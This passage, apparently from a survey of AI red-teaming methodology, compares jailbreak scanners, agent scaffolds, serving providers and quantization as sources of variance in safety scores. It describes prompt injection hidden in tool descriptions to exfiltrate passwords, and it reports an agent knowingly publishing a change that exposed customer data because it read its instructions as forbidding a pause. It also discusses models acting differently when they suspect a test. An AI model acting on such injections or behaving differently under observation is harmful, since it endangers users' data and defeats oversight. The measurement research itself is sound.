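|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

GPT-4o could therefore appear to fail on half of jailbreaks or on fewer than one in ten. The models' ranking was more consistent. Llama 3 had the lowest ASR with three of the scanners and the second lowest with Giskard, where GPT-4o beat it by only two prompts. Command R had the highest ASR with three scanners but the second lowest with PyRIT.

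Brokman and colleagues labelled over a thousand responses by hand to find out how much of the gap came from the graders, and calculated a margin of error for each ASR. For GPT-4o, the margin was 17 points for Garak and 9 for PyRIT. Even if grading errors had widened the gap by the full margins, about 20 of the 46 points between these two scanners would remain. Differences in the attacks probably explain much of what remains, since Garak uses fixed prompts from published research while PyRIT has a language model write new ones.

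However, the margins are rough, because the labels cover only about 25 responses for each of the 40 combinations of scanner, attack type and model. That is far too few to support some of the published margins, such as 0.01%. The labellers also judged each response by the goal of the attack that produced it, so they counted one of Garak's attacks as successful because the model adopted a persona, even though the persona's reply was harmless. Correcting the graders' errors therefore doesn't make the four ASRs measure the same thing.

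A newer comparison removes most of these differences. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam on the same 46 goals, such as leaking a customer's data from an online shop, spread across ten applications built on AI agents. All four tools had the same access and limit on attempts, and used GPT models to write their attacks. A separate program checked the application's records to see whether the violation had happened. With three runs per goal, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 25.4% of runs and DeepTeam in 21.0%.

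The tools' success rates differ by only about four points, compared with 47 for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The studies differ in their targets and in three of the four tools, so the shared goals and grader may not explain all of the improvement in agreement. The choice of goals also made agreement easier. All four tools failed every time on 28 of the 46 goals and succeeded every time on another seven. On the remaining 11, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 14 of 33 runs and DeepTeam in eight. This gap is wider, at 18 points, but chance could still explain it.

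Zhou and colleagues also gave partial credit for some goals, for example when an agent revealed two of three secrets. The average totals ranged from 8.8 points out of 46 for DeepTeam to 10.5 for PyRIT. Dreadnode's total varied from 8.5 to 12.5 between repetitions, so three repetitions are too few to rank the tools.

Tools with equal ASRs also differed in which goals they achieved. PyRIT and Dreadnode each succeeded at least once on 15 goals, but each achieved two that the other missed. Three of those four successes occurred in only one run of three, so some of the difference may be luck. A company that switched between these tools could still report the same ASR but have a different list of weaknesses to fix.

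## Changing the question format and the agent scaffold

A chat template adds markers around a request without changing its wording, but an agent's scaffold can also change the wording. The scaffold may split a request into parts, send each part to a separate copy of the model and combine the answers, so that each copy responds to text that isn't in the benchmark.

### One question in a map-reduce scaffold

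Here is an invented question in the style of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A passage says that Robert, who is 78, and Margaret, who is 24, met in a computer shop. The model must say who struggles with computers, and the options are (A) Robert, (B) not answerable and (C) Margaret. B is correct because the passage doesn't say. In a direct test, the model sees option B and can simply choose it.

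A map-reduce scaffold, which divides a job and then merges the results, handles the question in three steps:

1. The model receives the whole question with its options and breaks it into smaller questions. One of these might be "Are people in their seventies more likely to struggle with computers?"
2. A separate call, the worker, answers each smaller question. The worker doesn't see the options, so it never learns that "not answerable" is one of them. It might reasonably answer yes.
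3. A final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers. It sees that Robert is 78 and that a worker said yes, and it picks A.

The benchmark counts this as a biased answer, although the same model might have chosen B in a direct test. The direct test measures whether the model can identify that the passage gives no answer, while the scaffolded test also measures how much the model relies on its earlier answers to different questions.

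*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) traced 723 calls inside such a scaffold. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 first-step inputs and 75 of the 150 last-step inputs, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs.

### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The trace was part of a much larger experiment, which Gringras published in March 2026 and revised in October. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a sycophancy test (whether the model sides with an opinion the user stated) and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench (whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful). All except the XSTest and OR-Bench mix are multiple-choice.

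Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct, critic and map-reduce. In ReAct, the model reasons and uses tools in a loop. In the critic scaffold, a second call reviews the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may then revise it once.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, but added the sycophancy test and Mistral later. The final analysis used 60,112 responses, excluding 2,000 sycophancy responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

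The results are safety rates, so higher is better, unlike an ASR. The average was 75.9% with direct access. The table gives the change in points under each scaffold:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

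Map-reduce clearly lowered the average (95% interval −8.1 to −6.4). ReAct and the critic scaffold passed a test of equivalence to direct access, which requires the whole 90% interval to lie within two points of zero. This equivalence applies only to the average over this mix of benchmarks, in which the critic scaffold's loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA largely cancel out. On single benchmarks, only four of the eight results for these two scaffolds were equivalent to direct access.

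ReAct's small effect isn't surprising. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and it called the model again only after the model used one, which happened in about a quarter of cases. An agent that searches the web or runs code may well behave differently.

Gringras built the software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce effect shrinks to −5.6 points but remains highly significant.

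### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a second experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options:

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

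The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in the multiple-choice version, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% without the options.

The grading method changed along with the format. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open-ended answers, so a lenient judge could have produced some of the gain. The questions about AI were meant to check for this, but there were only ten. The 95% interval for their difference runs from −16 to +15 points, so leniency could still explain all of the gains on BBQ and TruthfulQA. Another language model reviewed 30 of the BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but human labels on the open-ended answers would be a much better test.

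Gringras's results on XSTest and OR-Bench depended heavily on the grader. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals with a keyword rule, and the revision used a language model, as originally planned. The two graders agreed only weakly over 11,622 responses (κ = 0.35). The keyword rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it put the rate at which intermediate calls leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% under the language model. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces over-refusal held up, with a drop of 15.3 points under one grader and 13.7 under the other.

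Simple bugs had effects just as large. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a program that searched for a single capital letter counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. Correcting this bug reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. The keyword rule and the bug both penalised long answers, which some scaffolds produce more often than others.

### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

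If map-reduce merely turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA should have risen. They fell because, or partly because, the last step still has to choose a letter and relies on workers who never saw the options. Gringras tested this by adding the options to every worker's prompt, using 200 questions from these two benchmarks:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
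|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the total loss, but the share ranged from 91% for Opus to none for Llama. The new prompt also included an instruction to workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

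Some map-reduce scaffolds hide the original question from their workers, but the version from LangChain, a popular agent framework, shows it to them. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost four points with LangChain's version and 28 points with Gringras's. As with attack programs, another team needs more than the scaffold's name to reproduce the result.

The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts also matters. The critic scaffold slightly improved accuracy on BBQ questions that the passage doesn't answer, from 96.8% to 98.6%, but reduced it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage does answer. Prompting the critic to look for bias apparently made the models too cautious. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's share of biased answers to questions the passage doesn't answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The drop in accuracy and the rise in biased answers both lower the BBQ score, but only the rise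 in biased answers means the model is more biased.

In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the review instructions. Mild instructions changed each model's BBQ score by at most four points. The most insistent instruction to check for bias lowered Mistral's score from 88.7% to 66.7%.

### Averages that hide large effects

Map-reduce changed the five models' average sycophancy score by less than half a point. But Opus fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models moved by −4.2, +1.2 and +3.3 points. With about 500 questions per model, chance could explain these three changes but not the two large ones.

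The variance model with crossed factors shows how this can happen. Let $H$ now stand for the scaffold and $TH$ for its interaction with the target. Apart from run error, switching scaffolds changes target $t$'s score by

$$\Delta_t=\big(H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}\big)+\big((TH)_{t,\text{new}}-(TH)_{t,\text{old}}\big).$$

The average estimates the first bracket, which is the same for every model. The second bracket differs between models and cancels out in the average. Asking more questions makes the average more precise but doesn't shrink the second bracket. The five sycophancy changes have a mean of about half a point and a standard deviation of 13 points, so the average barely helps predict how map-reduce will change a sixth model's sycophancy score.

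Opus may have done worse because it copied more of the user's views into the smaller questions. Half of its sets of questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Across the five models, final answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the questions included these details and 60.3% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and Gringras found it after the fact.

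The choice of scaffold can matter, even though it explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart. Scaffolds explain little of the overall variance partly because their opposite effects cancel. The benchmark figure is large mainly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, with direct scores from 34% on sycophancy to 91% on BBQ.

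Gringras also estimated G for a composite score averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds. G is the share of the variance in comparisons between models that comes from the models themselves. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be anywhere from useless to very good for ranking models. The interval is this wide mainly because only five models have complete results. The estimate also depends heavily on the sycophancy test, rising to 0.58 without it.

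So nobody has shown this composite safety score to be reliable, but the figure of 0.251 doesn't show that composite safety scores are unreliable. Even a precise low value would be open to interpretation, because the largest source of variance, at 59%, was that different models did well on different benchmarks. Resisting bias and not flattering users are separate traits, so a model can have one without the other, however well they are measured.

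### Attacks on coding agents

Gringras's benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal. None involves a jailbreak, so the size of these effects may not carry over to an ASR. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to red teaming. It tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five coding-agent scaffolds. Programs such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are scaffolds because they run the model's tools and working loop while separate software runs the test, though the paper calls them harnesses.

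The benchmark has 212 risk tasks. Some contain a harmful request from the user, and others hide an attack in material the agent reads while it works. In one task, a tool's description contains an instruction to attach the agent's private settings, including fake passwords, to a routine query. A local service records what arrives, and a program checks the record for the passwords. Using a program avoids the errors of a language-model grader, but it can detect only the harm it was written to detect.

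An agent might keep the passwords safe simply because it can't work the tool. Each risk task therefore has a capability twin, a harmless version of the same work. In this case, the twin replaces the passwords with public sample data, and the user openly asks the agent to send them. Every combination of model and scaffold attempts each risk task four times and each twin four times. Only tasks whose twin succeeds all four times count towards the ASR. The ASR is an ASR@4, the share of these tasks on which at least one of the four runs caused the harm. These are some of the results:

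| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Twins passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 85–89% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% | 95–99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% | 94–97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 91–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 84–95% |
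| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% | 93–97% |

Under Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max's ASR was 39.3 points lower, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. The gap doesn't depend on Codex either, because Qwen3.8-Max's ASR was also 28 to 41 points lower in the other three scaffolds that ran both models.

Other comparisons do depend on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 had a much lower harm rate than GPT-5.6-Sol under Mini-SWE-agent (28.4% against 60.8%) but a higher one under Codex (77.0% against 63.6%). GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the twins in both scaffolds. Chance does not plausibly explain its rise of almost 49 points from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex. Over the four repetitions, its harm rate for all five scaffolds together had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, which implies roughly two points for a single scaffold.

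Feng and colleagues conclude that the scaffold matters more for stronger models than for weaker ones. They found that stronger models more often caused harm on a given task in one scaffold but not in another. The conclusion is plausible, but the weaker group contains only two models, both from the Qwen3.5 family. Those models also caused harm on at least 81% of tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for their outcomes to differ between scaffolds. Even if the outcomes in two scaffolds were unrelated, they would differ on only 18% of tasks at an ASR of 90%, compared with 48% at an ASR of 40%.

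The overall ASRs support this less strongly. Apart from GLM-5.3, the stronger models' ASRs varied by 6 to 15 points between scaffolds, while the two weaker models' ASRs varied by 8 and 11 points. So a safer model has more tasks where the scaffold can change the outcome, but its overall ASR does not necessarily vary more.

The scaffolds' built-in instructions may be one cause. Codex tells the model to keep going until the task is completely resolved, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and published the change. In another Codex run, it decided that the instructions didn't override its safety judgement, and stopped. Kimi-K3's ASR was only 4 to 7 points higher under Codex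 than elsewhere, so the instructions don't affect every model as much as they may have affected GLM-5.3.

The scaffolds also request different amounts of reasoning from the model, and four of the five leave the temperature at the provider's default. Changing the scaffold in this study therefore changes several settings at once. The team switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, so the ASRs don't apply to those products with their safeguards on.

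### When a model recognises a test

A scaffold can also affect behaviour by making a test easier or harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the user and the output of the target's tools, which can look fake. The team built a scaffold on top of Petri that closely imitates Claude Code, and ran the same scenarios with and without it. With the new scaffold, every model tested mentioned the possibility of a test less often. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of transcripts, one from each setup, it judged the one from the new scaffold less test-like 74% of the time.

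If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a crude scaffold will produce a lower ASR than a realistic one with the same model and attacks. A crude scaffold could also raise the ASR, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that thinks someone is testing its coding skills may put finishing the task ahead of safety.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect by testing six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a waste beaker in which bleach would meet acid. Each model received the same information through six interfaces, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. On average, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm, but it rose by 65 points for the three open-weight models and hardly changed for the three closed ones.

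Among episodes with visible reasoning, suspicion of a test appeared in 19% of those that called for a single answer and 6% of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the open-weight models, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with such a suspicion and 39% of those without.

That difference is too small to explain the main result. DeepSeek's rate of unsafe actions rose by 78 points between chat and the simulated arm. Even if the model had suspected a test in every chat episode and in none with the arm, a 15-point effect would account for less than a fifth of the rise. The 15 points may be an overestimate, because suspicion was more common in the interfaces where models were safer anyway. However, a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The grading also differed, since a language model judged the single answers and a program checked the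 state of the simulator.

Some software changes make little difference. Alt also ran DeepSeek through two programs for connecting a model to the robot, on an earlier version of the benchmark. When it received text, the model acted unsafely 28 times with one program and 27 with the other. In the simulator, the counts were 35 and 38.

A realistic scaffold can't remove every clue that a model is being tested. When Souly and colleagues gave their scaffold ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were much easier to recognise, often because the stakes were unusually high. The team argues that this suspicion need not invalidate a test if the same task would also arouse it in real use.

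## Whether different providers serve the same model

The name of an open-weight model identifies a set of published weights, but providers can store those weights at different precisions, run them with different software and choose different default settings. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3.1 in the last quarter of 2025. Across the models they studied, providers differed more in context length, speed and error handling than in listed price.

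*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Four advertised 16-bit weights, 15 advertised 8-bit, eight advertised 4-bit and ten stated no precision. Six endpoints appeared to ignore the requested temperature. A red team could get different ASRs from two of these endpoints for the same model even if both providers were honest.

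### How serving differences affect refusals

Each of the common differences could move the refusal rate in either direction:

| Difference | How it could raise the refusal rate | How it could lower the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision (quantization) | Rounding errors push borderline requests towards refusal | Rounding errors push them towards compliance |
| Template or parser fault | A stray marker makes a request resemble a jailbreak | Without the marker that opens its turn, the model continues the request instead of answering it |
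| Sampling defaults | At a low temperature, a model that usually refuses a request always refuses it | A high temperature gives the less likely response, compliance, a better chance |
| Hidden system prompt | The prompt tells the model to be cautious | The prompt tells the model to help with everything |
| Shortened context | The model loses the earlier messages that made a harmful request look innocent | The model loses the system prompt that contained the safety rules |
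| Silent update | The new version has stricter safety training | The new version corrects over-refusal |
| Substitution | The cheaper model is more cautious | The cheaper model has had less safety training |

Filters added by the provider can also affect results. Timm and colleagues found that these filters could block a request on one try and let it through on the next.

A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean a higher ASR, because the provider may also cut off responses before they become harmful.

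Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) show in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that faults in an inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its text, can be hard to notice. They ran the same models on six engines. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78% of a set of maths problems on the reference engine but only 62% on Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers. Ollama had added an extra start marker to every prompt, even though the team had set it to leave prompts unchanged. It also penalised repeated words by default, which disrupts step-by-step reasoning. Removing the marker raised the score by 7 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 12. Ollama also needs a converted model file, and *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) notes that the converted weights are not identical to the originals.

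On JailbreakBench, the same model's ASR differed by up to 8.9 points between engines. This doesn't establish that any engine is safer, because chance could produce a similar gap. If each engine ran the benchmark's 100 behaviours once, and rounding differences changed a fifth of the verdicts at random between any two engines, each ASR would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of six such ASRs would average about 8 points.

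### Differences in capability

In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on competition maths at 11 providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% for six providers, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used the medium setting. Within days of the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. Anyone who tested the model on Azure both before and after the fix would have measured two different configurations with the same model name.

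OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test that providers can run to check, for example, whether their software handles tool calls correctly. Providers can use such tests to find faults before customers do, but must rerun them after every change.

Epoch AI, a research group, compared providers of five open models, including two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2, on 198 difficult science questions. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the problems were worse for the newer GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3. Some providers returned empty or cut-off responses, and some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. When requests for gpt-oss-120b went through the routing service OpenRouter, Amazon's cloud didn't receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort.

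Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers, so the gaps between providers partly reflect reliability. In red teaming, the same errors could raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on how the grader treats an empty or cut-off response.

The *Endpoint Accuracy Index* provides a reference for such comparisons. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the firm runs each model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, then gives the same three tests to every provider. The tests cover tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. With $a_e$ for the endpoint's accuracy on test $e$ and $r_e$ for the reference's,

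$$\text{Index}=\frac{100}{3}\sum_{e=1}^{3}\frac{a_e}{r_e}.$$

An endpoint that matches the reference scores 100. Each score has a 95% confidence interval based on variation between repeats, so the interval applies only to the questions tested. Artificial Analysis dates every result because a provider can change its set-up at any time.

An endpoint's precision label can mislead, because a 4-bit endpoint is a reduced copy only if the developer released the weights at a higher precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already at 4 bits, and the reference set-up for Kimi K3 also uses 4-bit weights for most of the model.

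Choosing one provider doesn't remove all the variation. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos with eight models at 33 providers. They classified each sentence 100 times at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, using a single provider would have removed less than half of the variance. On the team's own hardware, every label was reproducible.

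None of these tests is designed to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A low capability score is a good reason to suspect that an endpoint's ASR will also differ, but it doesn't show whether the ASR will be higher or lower. Even a perfect score is weak evidence that the ASR will match, because a model can keep its abilities and still change how often it refuses.

### Quantization and refusal

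The clearest evidence that a model can refuse less without losing capability comes from experiments on quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, an automatic measure of text quality roughly held or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with the GPTQ method. When a language model graded the responses, the largest change for any GPTQ copy was 51 points, so part of the 68-point fall depends on how refusals are counted.

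Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a change in the opposite direction. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and Qwen's 4-bit copy produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original.

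Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffled or random errors moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the estimated change, and larger errors produced larger changes. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors, which differ between quantization methods. Errors half the size of the real ones left Llama's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged but lowered its rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

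This helps explain why the two studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, made with a method called AWQ, refused 23 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya used a different method and tested jailbreaks instead of plain requests. Both studies found little change at 8 bits or with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for personal computers. With MXFP4, the 4-bit format of gpt-oss-120b, Kaya's Llama complied with jailbreaks 16 percentage points less often. The models tested are all much smaller than those most red teams rent, and larger models may be affected less.

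### Safety results from different providers

Comparisons of refusal or jailbreak rates for one open-weight model across several ordinary providers appear to be scarce. A related comparison concerns whether people can read a model's reasoning, which matters for safety because overseers may want to monitor it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek's R1 often mixed nonsense into its reasoning. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment and changed only the provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original experiment, 29.4% of examples scored above 7, while none scored above 5 in the rerun. The results differed even though both providers apparently used 8-bit weights.

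Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, come closer to comparing ASRs. They tested three resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where the responses come from. Researchers had used 17 such services in 187 papers. The team ran four jailbreaks through the resellers and the official services, and graded the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 1.

For GPT-5-mini under one attack, a reseller scored 0.04 and the official service 0.02, a difference that could easily be chance on a benchmark of 100 requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash under an attack called FlipAttack, the official service scored 0.90 and all three resellers scored about 0.67, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The resellers' accuracy on medical exam questions was also lower, at about 37% compared with 84% for the official service.

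A low harmfulness score can therefore come from a faulty endpoint. An endpoint that lost or cut off responses would do worse on medicine and look safer under attack, although Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. They also used a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. The tool identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, so a correct identification did not guarantee similar behaviour. For DeepSeek-Chat, the harmfulness scores were closer to the official ones, but the tool matched one reseller's version to a different model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. Similar safety scores are therefore weak evidence that two endpoints serve the same model.

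### Testing an endpoint against a reference

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed Model Equality Testing, which treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several responses from each. If both serve the same model, responses from different sources should resemble each other as much as responses from one source do. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures this:

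$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the endpoint, $z$ and $z'$ are responses from the trusted copy, and $k$ measures how similar two responses are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. The tester then shuffles the labels "endpoint" and "copy" many times to see how large the statistic becomes by chance.

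*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs only one response per prompt from the endpoint. It works with ordinary user prompts, which a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as tests and treat differently. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 responses locally and ranks the endpoint's response among them by how unlikely its words are under the local model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. One response that is less likely than 97 of the local ones means little, but if the ranks over 100 prompts cluster at one end, the endpoint fails the test.

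The team measured the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference, and averaged it over every share of altered responses from 0% to 100%:

| What the endpoint secretly served | Average power |
|---|---|
| The model with a jailbreaking system prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| A 4-bit copy | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| An 8-bit copy | 0.05 to 0.13 |

The test is designed to reject about 5% of identical models, so it practically can't detect some of the 8-bit copies. On live endpoints for Llama 3.2 3B, it found a difference in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another.

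A rejection means only that the texts differ in distribution. For Mistral 7B at one provider, the MMD test rejected equality every time, but Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each response, which few people would consider a safety problem. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Mei and colleagues designed *API-TAIL* to avoid rejecting honest providers for using different settings. The null hypothesis of the earlier tests is one exact configuration, whereas theirs is a whole set of acceptable ones, with various temperatures, repetition penalties, precisions and a default system prompt. Each response gets a score:

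$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token $t$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal when the claimed model samples the token at that position. A high $z$ indicates a response that the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

The test first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This corrects for changes that affect every response, such as a different sampling setting. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. For short responses from Qwen3.8-27B, an endpoint fails if more than seven out of 200 score above 3. Mei and colleagues set this limit by running the model under 18 acceptable configurations.

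The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the team classed as honest. When another model answered 10% of requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous Qwen release. One version of the test almost never detected it on long responses, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. A provider that documents adding its own system prompt failed 79% of tests on short responses and 99% on long ones. All eight 4-bit endpoints nearly always passed on short responses.

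### Rare harmful prompts

A pass on *API-TAIL* means the responses are consistent with at least one acceptable configuration. But acceptable configurations can differ in safety. They include reduced precision, which changed compliance with jailbreaks by ten points in Kaya's experiment. Tolerating this variation is right for catching fraud, but a red team also needs to know how much it changes the ASR.

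Harmful requests are also rare among ordinary prompts. Suppose an endpoint differs from the original only on harmful requests, and these make up one in 1,000 prompts. A test with 200 prompts has an 82% chance of including none. Even one or two could not push the count above seven.

Testing on harmful prompts helps, but comparing the wording of responses can still miss a difference in safety. One reseller's version of GPT-5-mini passed Zhang and colleagues' equality test on JailbreakBench, yet scored substantially lower than the official service under FlipAttack. The test missed about 19% of substitutions in controlled trials.

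Comparing verdicts directly is more informative for red teaming. The tester sends the same harmful requests to the endpoint and a reference copy, then grades both sets of responses with the same grader. In Kaya's Llama experiment, 54 of 400 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way. If verdicts changed in the same proportions, about 120 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference in compliance rate. The test would need more prompts if the provider's responses varied between runs or if the model rarely complied.

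### Closed models

Outsiders can't run a trusted copy of a closed model, so they can check a reseller by comparing it with the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did. They can check the developer's service only against its own past behaviour or another official seller.

Dated versions make this easier. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but faults can still affect responses. In August and early September 2025, for example, bugs in its serving systems degraded some of Claude's responses. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, all settings and any system fingerprint (a code that some providers return to identify the serving set-up). They also advise repeating important evaluations, because hidden parts of the service may change.

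A fixed set of control prompts, sent at regular intervals, can reveal such changes. The most useful prompts are those that the model refuses about half the time. Suppose a change in the service shifts the log-odds of refusal by a small amount $\varepsilon$. A prompt with refusal probability $p$ then changes by about $p(1-p)\varepsilon$, while the standard error from $n$ tries is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

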